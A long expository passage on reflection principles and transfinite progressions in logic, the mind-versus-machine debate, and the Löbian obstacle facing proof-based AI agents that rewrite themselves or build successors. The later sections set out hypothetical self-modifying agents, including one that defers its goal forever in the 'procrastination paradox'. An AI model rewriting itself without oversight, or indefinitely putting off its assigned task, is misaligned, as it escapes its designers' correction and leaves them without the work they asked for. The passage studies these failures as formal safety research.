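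For set theory, one can also add a name for every set, so that the scheme covers all sets instead of only numbers. But the axioms do not mention the new names, so a proof about a named set works for any other set as well. Local and uniform reflection then coincide, and neither adds anything to the theory.

### Proving consistency case by case

In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) argues that PA can already prove its own consistency, without an added soundness axiom, if we accept a kind of proof that mathematicians use but logicians have overlooked. For example, suppose someone claimed to have a method that, for any n, produces a pair of twin primes larger than n and a proof that it has done so. If we could also prove that the method always works, we would accept this as a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes.

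Artemov calls such an argument a selector proof. For a series of sentences F(0), F(1), F(2), …, a selector proof in PA has two parts:

- a selector, which is a program that takes a number n and outputs a PA proof of F(n);
- a verifier, which is a proof in PA that the program does this for every n.

Artemov's proof of the consistency of PA uses Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 theorem that PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments. For the fragment with the first n axioms, PA can define truth for all formulas up to a certain complexity and use this definition to show that the fragment does not prove 0 = 1. A program can write out this proof for any n, and PA can verify the program. Since any derivation in PA uses only finitely many axioms, the series of proofs covers every derivation.

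The result doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because Con(PA) is a single sentence about all numbers and a selector proof yields only the separate cases. Artemov proves that selector proofs add no theorems to PA. He also explains when we can turn a selector proof into an ordinary one. He calls a selector proof compact if some finite fragment of PA is enough for all the proofs the program outputs. PA proves uniform reflection for each of its finite fragments, so a compact selector proof can always be turned into an ordinary proof of "for every n, F(n)". Elijah Gadsby observed this in 2025. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out compact selector proofs of consistency but not non-compact ones. Artemov's proof is non-compact because the amount of induction it uses grows with n without limit.

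Whether this counts as proving consistency depends on whether a non-compact selector proof establishes the general claim. For Goodstein's theorem, PA can verify a recipe for proving each case, which amounts to a selector proof, but PA cannot prove the theorem itself. Someone who concludes from the recipe that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 has trusted all the proofs at once. A rule that always allows this step would give uniform reflection, because small reflection also has a selector proof.

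Selector proofs of consistency also exist for theories that nobody should trust. Mostowski's theorem applies to PA + ¬Con(PA), so this theory proves the consistency of each of its own finite fragments, and PA can verify the program that writes out the proofs. Yet the theory also proves its own inconsistency, so a selector proof of consistency is not a sufficient reason to trust a theory. Artemov has identified exactly which proofs of consistency Gödel's theorem forbids, but his result does not justify the step from PA to its soundness.

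### Repeating the step

A transfinite progression needs a justification that works again after each step. Proving soundness from truth axioms meets this requirement, but each step needs a new truth predicate, with induction for formulas that contain it. Ketland thinks that one should continue in this way for as long as one can make sense of the extensions. Tennant's step is even easier to repeat, because if it needs no justification the first time, it needs none later. He explicitly takes the theory with local reflection as a new starting point. But local reflection is the weaker principle to repeat, since no progression that starts from PA and is based on it proves Goodstein's theorem.

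Horsten's account, as it stands, supports only one step. His mathematician begins with a justified belief in the axioms of PA, and her entitlement to believe Con(PA) depends on that justification. After the first step, Con(PA) is one of her axioms, but she has not justified it. To reach the consistency of PA + Con(PA) in the same way, she would need a further argument that entitled beliefs can support new entitlements. Horsten, Fischer and Nicolai move toward such an argument in their work on Hypatia. According to Łełyk and Nicolai, they argue that entitlements to truth principles and to reflection can together lead to justified belief in new theorems.

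Believability gives ω rounds of uniform reflection within a single theory, because a person can reason about what is believable and then find the conclusion believable. This repetition depends on the necessitation rule, which Łełyk and Nicolai reject.

Łełyk and Nicolai's principles guarantee only one round of uniform reflection. Both principles hold if I(S) contains exactly the theorems of S + RFN(S), so to go further we must assume that commitments create new commitments. In their 2023 paper, they build this assumption into a series of theories, each describing the commitments that arise from earlier ones. They proved that the series yields every round of uniform reflection below ω² and conjectured that it reaches at least ω^ω. The ordinals come from a notation system fixed in advance, so the person doesn't have to prove that the ordering is well-founded. They leave open how far she could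 get if she had to.

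## Whether mathematicians reason like a progression

Three claims about progressions and human reasoning are easy to confuse. The first is that mathematicians in fact extend their theories by repeated reflection. The second is that idealised mathematicians, with unlimited time and memory, could do so. The third is that anyone who accepts a theory is obliged to accept its soundness, as the implicit commitment thesis holds. These claims need different kinds of evidence, because mathematical practice doesn't determine what an idealised mind could do, and neither practice nor ability determines what anyone ought to accept. Someone can also have good reasons to repeat the step from a theory to its soundness without ever doing so.

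### Intuition and ingenuity

Turing was thinking of an idealised reasoner when he explained the purpose of ordinal logics in his 1939 paper. He described mathematical reasoning, "rather schematically", as a combination of two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. We use intuition to make spontaneous judgements that don't result from conscious reasoning. We use ingenuity to support intuition by arranging propositions, and perhaps figures or drawings, so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain. For example, we may judge at once that every positive integer has a unique factorization into primes, or we may prove it in detail. The proof also relies on intuitive judgements, but they are less open to criticism.

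A formal logic separates intuition from ingenuity more sharply. We use intuition to see that its rules are valid, and after that we need only ingenuity, to decide which rules to apply. Before Gödel, some people hoped that a finite number of rules could replace all the intuitive judgements of mathematics. Turing went to "the opposite extreme" and eliminated ingenuity. Since a machine can list all the theorems of a formal logic, anyone with unlimited patience can find any proof that exists.

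Gödel's theorem means some intuition must remain. Turing wanted a logic that shows clearly where intuition enters, puts as little strain on it as possible, and gives correct results whenever the intuitive judgements are correct. In an ordinal logic, the only intuitive step is to recognize that an expression names an ordinal, and the rest is calculation. He also sketched a logic modelled on Gentzen's work, in which we add the axiom that an expression names an ordinal "whenever we feel certain" that it does. This anticipates Kreisel's autonomy condition, which requires a proof instead of a feeling of certainty.

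Turing underestimated how much he was asking of intuition. In a footnote, he equated judging that an expression names an ordinal with judging that a Π₂ sentence is true, although no arithmetical formula defines O.

Turing didn't offer this as a description of working mathematicians. He said he was leaving out the "most important faculty", which distinguishes interesting topics from others. Hodges (2002), in *Alan Turing*, reads the paper as a study of what the mind does when it isn't following a rule, and notes that Turing made no suggestion about what happens in the brain at such moments. The paper also introduced the oracle, an imaginary device that answers a class of questions no machine can answer. Max Newman, who had taught Turing logic, later compared it to a mathematician "having an idea". Hodges objects that no human could do what this oracle does, and suggests that the comparison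 better fits another oracle in the paper, which recognizes ordinal notations. But that oracle is far more powerful, so it is an even less plausible model of a human faculty.

### Lucas and Good

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem shows minds are not machines. Suppose a machine prints theorems of arithmetic. Someone who understands Gödel's construction can write down a sentence that the machine will never print if it is consistent, and can see that the sentence is true.

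The statistician I. J. Good, in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967, republished 2003), called this a hollow victory, because a second machine can carry out Gödel's construction too. Let F₀ be the first machine, and let each F_(n+1) print the theorems that follow from the axioms of F_n and the Gödel sentence of F_n. A single program, F_ω, can print everything that any of these machines prints. The human player can then write down a Gödel sentence for F_ω, another program can add it, and so on. The two sides are then competing to count through the ordinals, and Good concluded that Lucas's side would have to argue from "transfinite counting" rather than from Gödel's theorem.

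Reaching a given stage requires a code for its ordinal and for all the smaller ones. Good believed that a sufficiently well-written program could count through the ordinals as far as any person can. If Lucas describes how he improves on each machine, a programmer can turn the description into a program, and Good thought that without such a description Lucas hasn't made a case.

In a rejoinder, Lucas said that Good had misunderstood the game, and that he was not claiming minds are superior to machines. In Lucas's view, a mechanist who thinks a particular person is equivalent to a machine should say which machine. The person can then produce that machine's Gödel sentence, so the two are not equivalent. A second machine could also produce the sentence, but this doesn't matter because the mechanist named the first. Lucas said his original paper had taken the argument as far as ω and Good was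 taking it further, but the principle was the same.

Lucas is right that the second machine doesn't save the claim about the first. But the person wins a round only if she can see that the machine is consistent, since otherwise she has no reason to believe its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can name the machine that lists the theorems of T_a, where a is an ordinal notation constructed by Turing's method to depend on some unsettled Π₁ sentence. If the sentence is false, the machine is inconsistent. Lucas would therefore have to settle the sentence before he could answer, and Gödel's theorem doesn't help him do that.

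Visser (2020), in *Meeting on Neutral Ground*, objects to treating the comparison as a contest. A fair contest between a person and a machine needs a criterion of success that favours neither, and he argues that applying such a criterion hides what is most essentially human.

### Penrose and Feferman

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument, most fully in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human mathematicians do not establish truths using an algorithm they could know to be sound. He appealed partly to the work on progressions. No algorithm fixed in advance can continue adding Gödel sentences through all the computable ordinals, and repeating Gödel's construction does not give a mechanical procedure for establishing the truth of Π₁ sentences.

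In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, his 1995 review of the book, Feferman agreed with both remarks but corrected much of the logic around them. For instance, Penrose had credited him with Turing's completeness theorem. Penrose had also claimed that a consistent system remains consistent when we add its Gödel sentence, a mistake Good had made in 1967. Feferman's counterexample is PA + ¬Con(PA). Someone who wants to keep adding Gödel sentences therefore needs to know more than that the starting system is consistent. It is enough to know that the system proves no false Σ₁ sentence, since each extension then has this property too.

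Feferman didn't think the errors alone undermined Penrose's conclusion, and his main objections were philosophical. Penrose assumed that we recognize a system as sound by understanding what it is about and seeing that its axioms are true. Feferman replied that there are other ways to establish consistency. For example, proof theory can reduce the consistency of one system to that of another that we have better reasons to accept. He also considered the idea of a single intended interpretation of set theory highly problematic. He was convinced that computational models of the mind are extremely implausible, but said Penrose's argument hadn't strengthened this conviction.

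In his reply, Penrose (1996) accepted the technical corrections and complained that nearly all his critics had missed his main new argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F contains all the methods of proof that humans could in principle use. Penrose abbreviates this to "I am F".
2. Let F′ be F together with the assumption "I am F".
3. A mathematician reasons that if she is F, then F is sound, and so is F′. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
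4. But she has just derived that sentence from the assumption that she is F, and F′ is supposed to contain all such derivations. So she is not F.

Line 3 requires her to trust all her methods of proof at once. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that this trust itself produces the contradiction. He and Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, pointed out that the same contradiction arises even if F is not computational.

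Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless if the system asserts only Π₁ sentences. He imagined a non-mechanical system that asserts exactly the true Π₁ sentences and believes that all its assertions are true. This belief is not a Π₁ sentence, so the system never has to assert it.

The example is coherent, but it doesn't support line 3. A machine that didn't know its own program could also believe in general that its assertions are true. Line 3 also requires the mathematician to keep trusting herself while supposing that she is a particular machine. By Penrose's own argument, no sound machine does this with its actual program. To conclude that humans are not machines, he needs to show that humans can rightly do it. His reason is that believing what one can derive in a system "entails" believing that the system is sound. His critics need not accept this strong form of the implicit commitment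 thesis.

### Choosing notations mechanically

Penrose and Feferman agreed that no mechanical procedure covers all the computable ordinals. We can be more precise about what such a procedure would miss. Suppose a program R lists only genuine notations a₀, a₁, a₂, …, for example by carrying out an autonomous progression. Assume also that the starting theory T₀ contains PA and is sound.

1. Let U be the theory that has all the axioms of T_(a₀), T_(a₁), T_(a₂) and so on. A computer can list these axioms by running R and listing the axioms of each theory as its notation appears.
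2. Every stage at a genuine notation is sound, so U is sound.
3. By Gödel's theorem, U does not prove Con(U), which is a true Π₁ sentence.
4. By Turing's completeness theorem, there is a notation b for ω + 1 such that T_b proves Con(U). Since U does not prove this sentence, b is not on R's list.

So every mechanical rule that lists only genuine notations misses some notation for an ordinal as small as ω + 1. In a contest to name ordinals, a machine may reach ordinals far larger than ω + 1 and still lose to someone who describes ω + 1 in a way that the machine doesn't recognize. Reaching larger ordinals doesn't remove this difficulty in recognizing descriptions.

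Anyone who trusts R can easily find the missing notation. If she knows that T₀ is sound and that R lists only genuine notations, she knows that Con(U) is true, and Turing's algorithm computes b from Con(U). She can then add b to the list. A program can do the same, but the resulting rule R′ misses another notation. Good was right that the improvement is mechanical once we have a trustworthy rule. But no mechanical procedure picks out all and only the trustworthy rules, because it could then find every genuine notation, which is impossible.

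Someone who could recognize every genuine notation without following a rule would surpass every machine. But to assume that someone has this ability is already to assume that they surpass every machine, and, as Franzén replied to Shapiro, the completeness theorems add nothing to that assumption.

The argument about R therefore doesn't show that human minds surpass machines, or that they are machines. To show that they surpass machines, we would need evidence that no mechanical list of genuine notations contains every notation people can recognize, and no theorem about progressions supplies it. If R did list exactly the notations that a certain person could ever recognize, her ability to recognize them would be mechanical. But she could never know that R lists only genuine notations, because if she knew that, she would recognize b as well.

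Gödel thought there might be a machine that proves exactly what humans can prove, and that we might even discover it empirically without being able to see that it is sound. Penrose admits that this is logically possible but finds it far-fetched, because the machine's algorithm would have to deal correctly with questions beyond standard set theory, which made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. A mechanist can reply that it favoured a general capacity for reasoning that is computational. Progressions don't help to resolve this disagreement, which is about evolution and the brain.

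Whenever we know that a theory is sound, we also know something it doesn't prove. Franzén took the title of his 2004 book *Inexhaustibility* from this more modest conclusion. It doesn't follow that our knowledge goes beyond every theory, since there may be a theory that contains everything we could know but whose soundness we can't recognize.

### Idealised minds

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel claimed only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable. Feferman quotes George Boolos's response that it isn't obvious what it means to say the mind is a finite machine. According to the logician Roman Kossak, Peter Koellner has since given a formal framework that validates Gödel's disjunction, while logicians have thoroughly analysed and rejected Lucas's and Penrose's arguments for its first half.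 Koellner asks only whether an idealised mind and an idealised machine would produce the same mathematical outputs, and stresses that this does not fully capture what it means to mechanise the mind.

Shapiro, who surveyed the debate in 1998, concluded that no plausible version of mechanism is precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to refute. Progressions show why this precision is hard to achieve. If mechanism is about the arithmetical truths that people *will* ever know, there are presumably only finitely many, and some machine prints exactly those. If it is about the truths that they *can* know, we have to imagine people who never die, run out of paper or make mistakes. We must also decide how far these people can iterate reflection, and along which notations. A machine can match them if they follow a mechanical rule, but not if they can recognize every notation in O. Whether a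 machine can match them therefore depends on how we idealise them, and facts about real people don't determine which idealisation to use.

Wrigley (2019), in *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory*, argues that the best model of Gödel's non-mechanical mind is a theory obtained by iterating a soundness principle over PA through the transfinite. Feferman's theorem implies that such a mind would need a general ability to select suitable ordinals. Wrigley sees "every reason to suppose that we do not" have this ability. He concludes that some arithmetical truths have no proof that humans could recognize.

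His argument about the ability is convincing, but it implies only that iterated reflection leaves some truths unproved. Concluding that humans can't prove them at all would also require ruling out other ways of arriving at new axioms, and mathematicians do use some.

### How mathematicians extend their theories

The progression is a poor description of what mathematicians actually do. Most of them don't need even one step of it. Feferman reports that most everyday mathematics can be formalized in relatively weak systems, and that all the mathematics used in science seems to fit into a system that is proof-theoretically reducible to PA. Mathematicians also don't find proofs by searching through lists of theorems, as Turing's patient reasoner does. Feferman calls that idea ridiculous and says they rely on a combination of "heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration" for which there are no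 general rules.

Franzén notes that many non-specialists think of iterating Gödel's construction when they consider the incompleteness theorem. But iteration has remained mainly something logicians study rather than a method number theorists use. Even Goodstein's theorem, which follows from PA with one step of uniform reflection, was first proved by a direct argument about ordinals.

When mathematicians do go beyond an accepted theory, they tend to take much larger steps. A large cardinal axiom asserts that there is an infinite set so large that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove it exists. One of the weakest states that an inaccessible cardinal κ exists. If it does, the sets that appear before stage κ in the usual construction of the universe of sets form a structure, V_κ, in which all the axioms of ZFC are true.

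We can compare this axiom with a progression of uniform reflection that starts from ZFC. ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal proves that for every a in O, all the theorems of ZFC_a are true in V_κ. The proof is by transfinite induction:

- All the theorems of ZFC itself are true in V_κ.
- Suppose that everything ZFC_b proves is true in V_κ. Because V_κ contains only the ordinary natural numbers, a sentence has a proof according to V_κ only if it really has one. So the reflection axioms for ZFC_b are true in V_κ too.
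- At a limit, each axiom already belongs to an earlier stage.

The same arithmetical sentences are also true in V_κ and in the full universe, so a single axiom implies that the arithmetical theorems of every stage are true. To use a particular stage, one must still show that its notation denotes an ordinal.

Set theorists don't argue for large cardinals by saying that accepting ZFC commits them to accepting its soundness. According to Cheng, Koellner considers it relevant whether an axiom explains the central facts of its field, predicts or organizes further results, has fruitful consequences, and fits into the hierarchy of natural theories. Koellner's case for new axioms about sets of numbers relies on the deep connections between large cardinals and determinacy, which concerns winning strategies in infinite games. He leaves open whether there is a decisive reason for or against the continuum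 hypothesis, which concerns the size of the set of real numbers.

Such reasons resemble those for theories in natural science, and philosophers disagree about how strong they are. Gödel endorsed the comparison, but Wrigley argues that Gödel's platonism doesn't justify it, and that this leaves much of the large cardinal programme without adequate philosophical support. He also considers axioms that set theorists call "reflection principles". Under these axioms, roughly, whatever is true of the whole universe of sets is already true in some smaller part of it, so they are not statements of soundness. Wrigley agrees with Koellner that the ones we might justify by reflecting on the concept of a set don't greatly reduce the incompleteness of set theory.

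These disputes matter for arithmetic too. Harvey Friedman has found arithmetical sentences that can be proved only with large cardinal axioms. Cheng therefore thinks our justification for choosing between an arithmetical sentence and its negation can vary with the strength of the set theory needed to decide the sentence.

Even for Con(PA), Cheng uses several arguments. He points out that PA + Con(PA) is the first step of the progression, that it is stronger than PA in a sense in which PA + ¬Con(PA) is not, and that PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a false Σ₁ sentence. In one argument, he mistakenly says that iterating consistency along a "natural" notation system can establish every true Π₁ sentence. Turing's theorem requires notations contrived to give this result. Cheng's other arguments don't depend on the mistaken claim.

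Reflection is therefore one of several reasons for accepting new axioms, and mathematicians seldom apply it repeatedly. So the success of mathematics is little evidence that long chains of self-trust are reliable. Mathematicians' practice doesn't refute the claim that someone who accepts a theory should accept its soundness, since people may have commitments they never act on.

### Computable humans

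In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied artificial agents that act on proofs and build successors. By Löb's theorem, such an agent cannot in general prove that a successor using the same theory will reason soundly. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remarked that if humans are computable and can avoid this difficulty, machines should be able to avoid it in the same way.

If some program describes how a person reasons, a machine can run it. This conditional is hard to dispute. Good made much the same point when he said that a program could count ordinals as far as any person could. Lucas and Penrose would deny that human reasoning is computable, but their arguments don't show that it isn't.

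The remark is less helpful for designing an agent, because it doesn't show that humans have a way round the difficulty. Mathematicians trust PA and ZFC without having proved either theory sound within itself. They rely on informal understanding, experience with the axioms, and arguments in stronger theories. They have extended their trust only a few steps, so we have no example of a person who extended it indefinitely and remained reliable.

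People may also avoid Löb's theorem because they don't reason within one consistent theory. They accept some claims on fallible grounds, revise them later, and probably hold some inconsistent beliefs. A machine could do the same, but it would lose the guarantee that makes proofs attractive as a basis for action. This comparison is a good reason to think the difficulty comes from requiring a proof of soundness rather than from being a machine. It doesn't give us reason to expect that an agent can keep that requirement and still approve a successor that uses the same theory.

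## Why proof-based agents must trust weaker successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents do keep that requirement. Their 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, describes machines that can build other machines or rewrite their own programs, but only after proving that the result will be acceptable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a design that approves successors of nearly the same design, which can then approve their own successors, much as copies of one tile cover a floor.

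A parent cannot check a clever successor by predicting everything it will do, because a parent that could do so would be just as clever. *New report*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the Vingean principle. The parent must instead reason in general terms, for example from the fact that the successor acts only when it has a certain kind of proof. MIRI thought it unlikely that real machines would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best available formal model of such abstract reasoning.

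### What the parent has to prove

Call an outcome acceptable if it meets the agent's goal or disturbs nothing. The parent, A, uses a theory T. It takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the outcome will be acceptable. The successor, B, follows the same rule with a theory T′. Let Safe(b) be the sentence "if B takes action b, the outcome is acceptable". To build B, the parent needs a proof like this:

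1. Suppose that A builds B.
2. B takes an action b only after finding a proof of Safe(b) in T′. A can establish this by inspecting B's program.
3. If B takes no action, nothing changes, so the outcome is acceptable.
4. If B takes some action b, then T′ proves Safe(b), by line 2.
5. Since T′ proves Safe(b), Safe(b) is true.
6. B takes action b, so by Safe(b) the outcome is acceptable.
7. Therefore, if A builds B, the outcome is acceptable.

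At line 5, the parent A assumes that whatever its successor B proves is true. The other lines depend only on B's program and its surroundings. Because A doesn't know which action B will choose, line 5 must hold for every b, so A needs the axiom of RFN(T′) for the formula Safe(x). B's possible actions include building another agent, so the proof also covers B's own successors.

If A could see B's proof, it could check the proof and accept the conclusion without line 5. A commenter on the forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* similarly argues that an agent can trust a future self it can simulate in full, and that the problem arises with chains of reasoning it has not foreseen. Under the Vingean principle, unforeseen reasoning is the normal case.

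Suppose the parent and successor use the same theory (T′ = T). By Löb's theorem, T proves line 5 only if it already proves Safe(b) for every b. The parent would have to know in advance that every action available to B is safe, which would make B's own proofs unnecessary.

Suppose, for example, that B can do only one thing, d, and that T proves d would have an unacceptable outcome. B searches the proofs in T and does d if it finds a proof of Safe(d). Since the outcome of d would be unacceptable, Safe(d) is equivalent to "B never does d". But B does d exactly if T proves this sentence, so the sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability in T, as in Gödel's construction. If T is consistent, the sentence is true and T doesn't prove it. B is then harmless, but A cannot prove this, because if T were inconsistent, B would find a proof of Safe(d) and do d.

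### Other designs with the same obstacle

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) reached the same limit with a more flexible design. Their agent has a default policy and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion if the proof is correct, or the default if it is not.

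If the designers believe the theorems of T, they can see that this agent will do at least as well as its default. The agent should be able to use the same argument to approve a successor of this kind, but it must then assume that T is sound. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this assumption only if it also proved that the successor's default is the worst of all possible policies.

Fallenstein and Soares also apply the argument to Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves once they have proved that the change is an improvement. A Gödel machine can't prove that a successor with the same theory is consistent. It also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite, because it can't prove that its current theory is consistent. If that theory is inconsistent, the unmodified machine might approve anything, including the best possible policy.

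### Going down the hierarchy

Line 5 causes no difficulty if the parent's theory contains RFN(T′). Progressions of uniform reflection provide such theories, and Fallenstein and Soares use one that starts with ZFC as T₀. An agent that starts with T₇ can prove that T₆ is sound, so it can build a successor that uses T₆. That successor can build one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

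The same rule applies to infinite stages if we index them by a single natural notation system, such as the Cantor normal forms. An agent at stage α can approve a successor at stage β by this argument exactly when β is smaller than α:

- If β < α, T_α contains T_(β+1) and therefore RFN(T_β).
- If β ≥ α, T_β contains T_α. If T_α proved RFN(T_β), it would prove Con(T_β), and therefore its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

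Each generation must therefore have a smaller ordinal than its parent. No sequence of ordinals descends forever, so every chain of successors is finite.

Starting at ω doesn't avoid this, although there are infinitely many stages below it. The agent must choose a finite stage n for its first successor, and that successor has only n rewrites left. If the agent chooses a million, the chain has 1,000,001 rewrites. The agent can't let its successor choose n later. To approve that plan, it would have to prove that all the finite stages are sound. Since T_ω is their union, this would imply the consistency of T_ω, which the agent can't prove. An agent at ω + 1 can approve the plan, and its successor at ω then chooses n. A forum discussion of a related design, *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, also concludes that with ordinals, the chain can be arbitrarily long but never infinite.

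The limit to finitely many rewrites is not much of a restriction in practice. An agent at stage ω^ω could choose its successors' stages by following the ordinals in the Goodstein sequence from 4, which would allow almost as many rewrites as that enormous sequence has terms. Fallenstein and Soares also count leaving the program unchanged as a rewrite, so an agent uses up a stage at every time step just by running, but even then the stages would outlast any real machine.

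The loss of mathematical strength is the more serious problem. An agent that uses PA + RFN(PA) can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its successor, which uses PA, cannot. The successor can't rely on its parent's proof either, because it cannot prove that the parent's theory is sound. If the base theory is ZFC, the practical loss would probably be small, since all the agents keep ordinary mathematics. But an agent would still have to give up some of its theory to make even a trivial repair to its program, including one unrelated to how it reasons. Fallenstein and Soares say that this solution does not seem particularly satisfactory, though it may lead to better ones.

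### The procrastination paradox

To fully trust an equal, the agent would need a theory that has its own uniform reflection scheme among its axioms. The diagonal lemma gives such an extension of ZFC, but the theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so an agent that used it could justify anything. Fallenstein and Soares describe a simple case in which reasoning that looks sensible leads to a bad decision.

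An agent has the goal that a certain button be pressed, and it doesn't matter when. At each time step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I don't press the button now. At the next step, I will either press it or have an argument that I will press it later.
2. In both cases, I will press the button eventually.
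3. So I don't have to press it now.

The agent can reason this way at every step, so it never presses the button. The mistake is in line 2, which relies on a future argument just as line 5 of the parent's proof relies on the successor's theorems. Each argument depends on a later one, and none depends on an actual press.

An agent that uses ZFC cannot justify line 2, so it can't justify waiting. If pressing is its default, it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

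The descending hierarchy passes this test. An agent with T₇ can justify waiting, because its successor uses T₆ and T₇ proves that the theorems of T₆ are true. The agents with T₆, T₅ and so on can justify waiting in the same way, but the agent with T₀ has no such argument and must press the button. An agent that starts at ω^ω may put this off for an extremely long time, but not forever. Leaving a task to a successor is safe because the chains are finite, even though this looked like a defect.

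The paradox doesn't depend much on formal proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the resulting system is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. A similar difficulty arises for belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, considers KD45, a standard logic in which an agent's beliefs are consistent and the agent knows what it believes and what it doesn't. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then A", Löb's theorem holds for belief. In KD45 the agent believes that its beliefs are consistent, so by Löb's theorem it also believes a contradiction. People probably escape this because they don't always know what they believe or draw every conclusion that follows from it. The argument applies to ideal reasoners, which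 designers of proof-based agents are trying to approximate.

### Why mathematicians go up and agents go down

The mathematician and the agent both use the fact that T_(α+1) proves the soundness of T_α. The mathematician moves from T_α to T_(α+1), while the agent already uses T_(α+1) and builds a successor that uses T_α.

The mathematician moves to stronger theories and the agent to weaker ones because only the agent needs a proof before it moves. The mathematician already uses PA and has decided, on informal grounds, that it is sound, so she adds RFN(PA) as an axiom without having proved it in PA. She can then prove, in the stronger theory, that her earlier theorems were true. The agent's proof has to come first, and it has to cover reasoning that hasn't happened yet.

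If the mathematician had to meet the agent's standard, she could not move up the hierarchy. Suppose she uses PA today and expects to use PA + RFN(PA) tomorrow. She can't prove in PA that the theorems she proves tomorrow will be true, and she couldn't do so even if she planned to stay with PA. She could approve her future self by proof only if that self used a weaker theory. An agent could climb the hierarchy if its design let it add soundness axioms without proof. But adding an axiom is a way of rewriting itself, so the rule that it must prove its successors sound also prevents this.

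The participant who discussed unforeseen reasoning also distinguishes the logic an agent uses from the logic it would explicitly endorse. An agent that acts on its own proofs in T relies on T tacitly, without needing a statement that T is sound, but it needs such a statement to approve another agent's reasoning in T. A mathematician who adds a reflection principle makes her tacit reliance explicit, and the implicit commitment thesis holds that she was already committed to the principle. Even if the thesis is true, it does not help the agent, because a commitment to RFN(T) does not provide a proof of RFN(T) in T.

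The two directions also depend on each other. An agent can start at stage seven only if its designers trust T₇. They cannot prove in ZFC that T₇ is sound, so they must accept it as mathematicians do, either one step at a time or by accepting something stronger, such as the existence of an inaccessible cardinal. The agent starts with the trust that its designers built up without proof, and each generation of successors has one stage less of it.

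### Acting on implicit commitment

Perhaps an agent could act on its confidence in T without proving that T is sound. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that every agent needs such confidence to use its own proofs, and that this confidence covers proofs in T from any other source. A critic in the post's discussion replies that an agent with this confidence is using a stronger theory, T plus the soundness of T, and still can't trust another agent that uses the same stronger theory. A defender of the post suggests that both agents could have this confidence but accept only proofs in T.

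The critic's argument is stronger. If the parent may act only on proofs in T, it can't build the successor, because T does not prove that doing so is safe. If the parent may also act on its confidence in T, a successor of the same design may too, so the parent needs confidence in more than T to trust it.

Another approach keeps the theory T and changes the rule for acting. An agent may take any action that it has proved safe in T, and may also build any successor that provably follows this same rule. T gains no new axioms, so it remains consistent, and the chain of equals can continue forever. If the agents only have to avoid harm, and T is sound, the rule works. For the chain to cause harm, some agent would have to take the first harmful action other than building a successor, and it would need a proof in T that this action was safe, which a sound theory cannot provide. But if the agents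 have to achieve something, the rule lets them procrastinate forever, because each agent may leave the button to the next. The agents also never prove that the rule is safe, so they depend entirely on the designers' judgement that T is sound.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a more careful version. Weaver starts with a machine whose assistant does nothing but prove theorems. If the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence A in the machine's own theory, S, the machine must still check the proof line by line before acting on A. His first remedy is a rule that whenever A permits an action, "S proves A" permits it too. The machine then acts as if S were sound, but never asserts that it is.

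This rule doesn't cover every case. The machine may prove "for every n, S proves A(n)" when the action requires "for every n, A(n)", as with PA and Goodstein's theorem. Or it may prove "A, or S proves A" without being able to prove either part.

Weaver therefore extends S with a predicate "assertible", which applies to sentences for which there is a perfect rational justification. It obeys these principles, among others:

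- If A, then A is assertible.
- If each A(n) is assertible, then so is "for every n, A(n)".
- If A → B and A are assertible, then so is B.

No axiom allows the inference from "A is assertible" to A, and the law that every sentence is true or false does not apply to sentences about assertibility. Adding one axiom, which states that the main axioms are assertible, gives a theory that proves all of its own theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory cannot then conclude that they are true. Instead, the machine treats "A is assertible" as permitting any action that A permits. This also handles the two cases where the simpler rule failed.

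If S is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. Weaver's example is PA + ¬Con(PA), whose extension is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every sentence is then assertible, and the machine can justify any action. Without the new rule, the machine would still have some false beliefs but could not justify every action. An agent that acts on implicit commitment therefore depends even more on the soundness of its starting theory.

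Delegating actions remains harder than delegating proofs. In the parent's proof, the agent can now replace line 5 with "Safe(b) is assertible". It can then prove "if I build B, it is assertible that the outcome is acceptable". But it needed to prove either "if I build B, the outcome is acceptable" or that this whole sentence is assertible, and neither follows.

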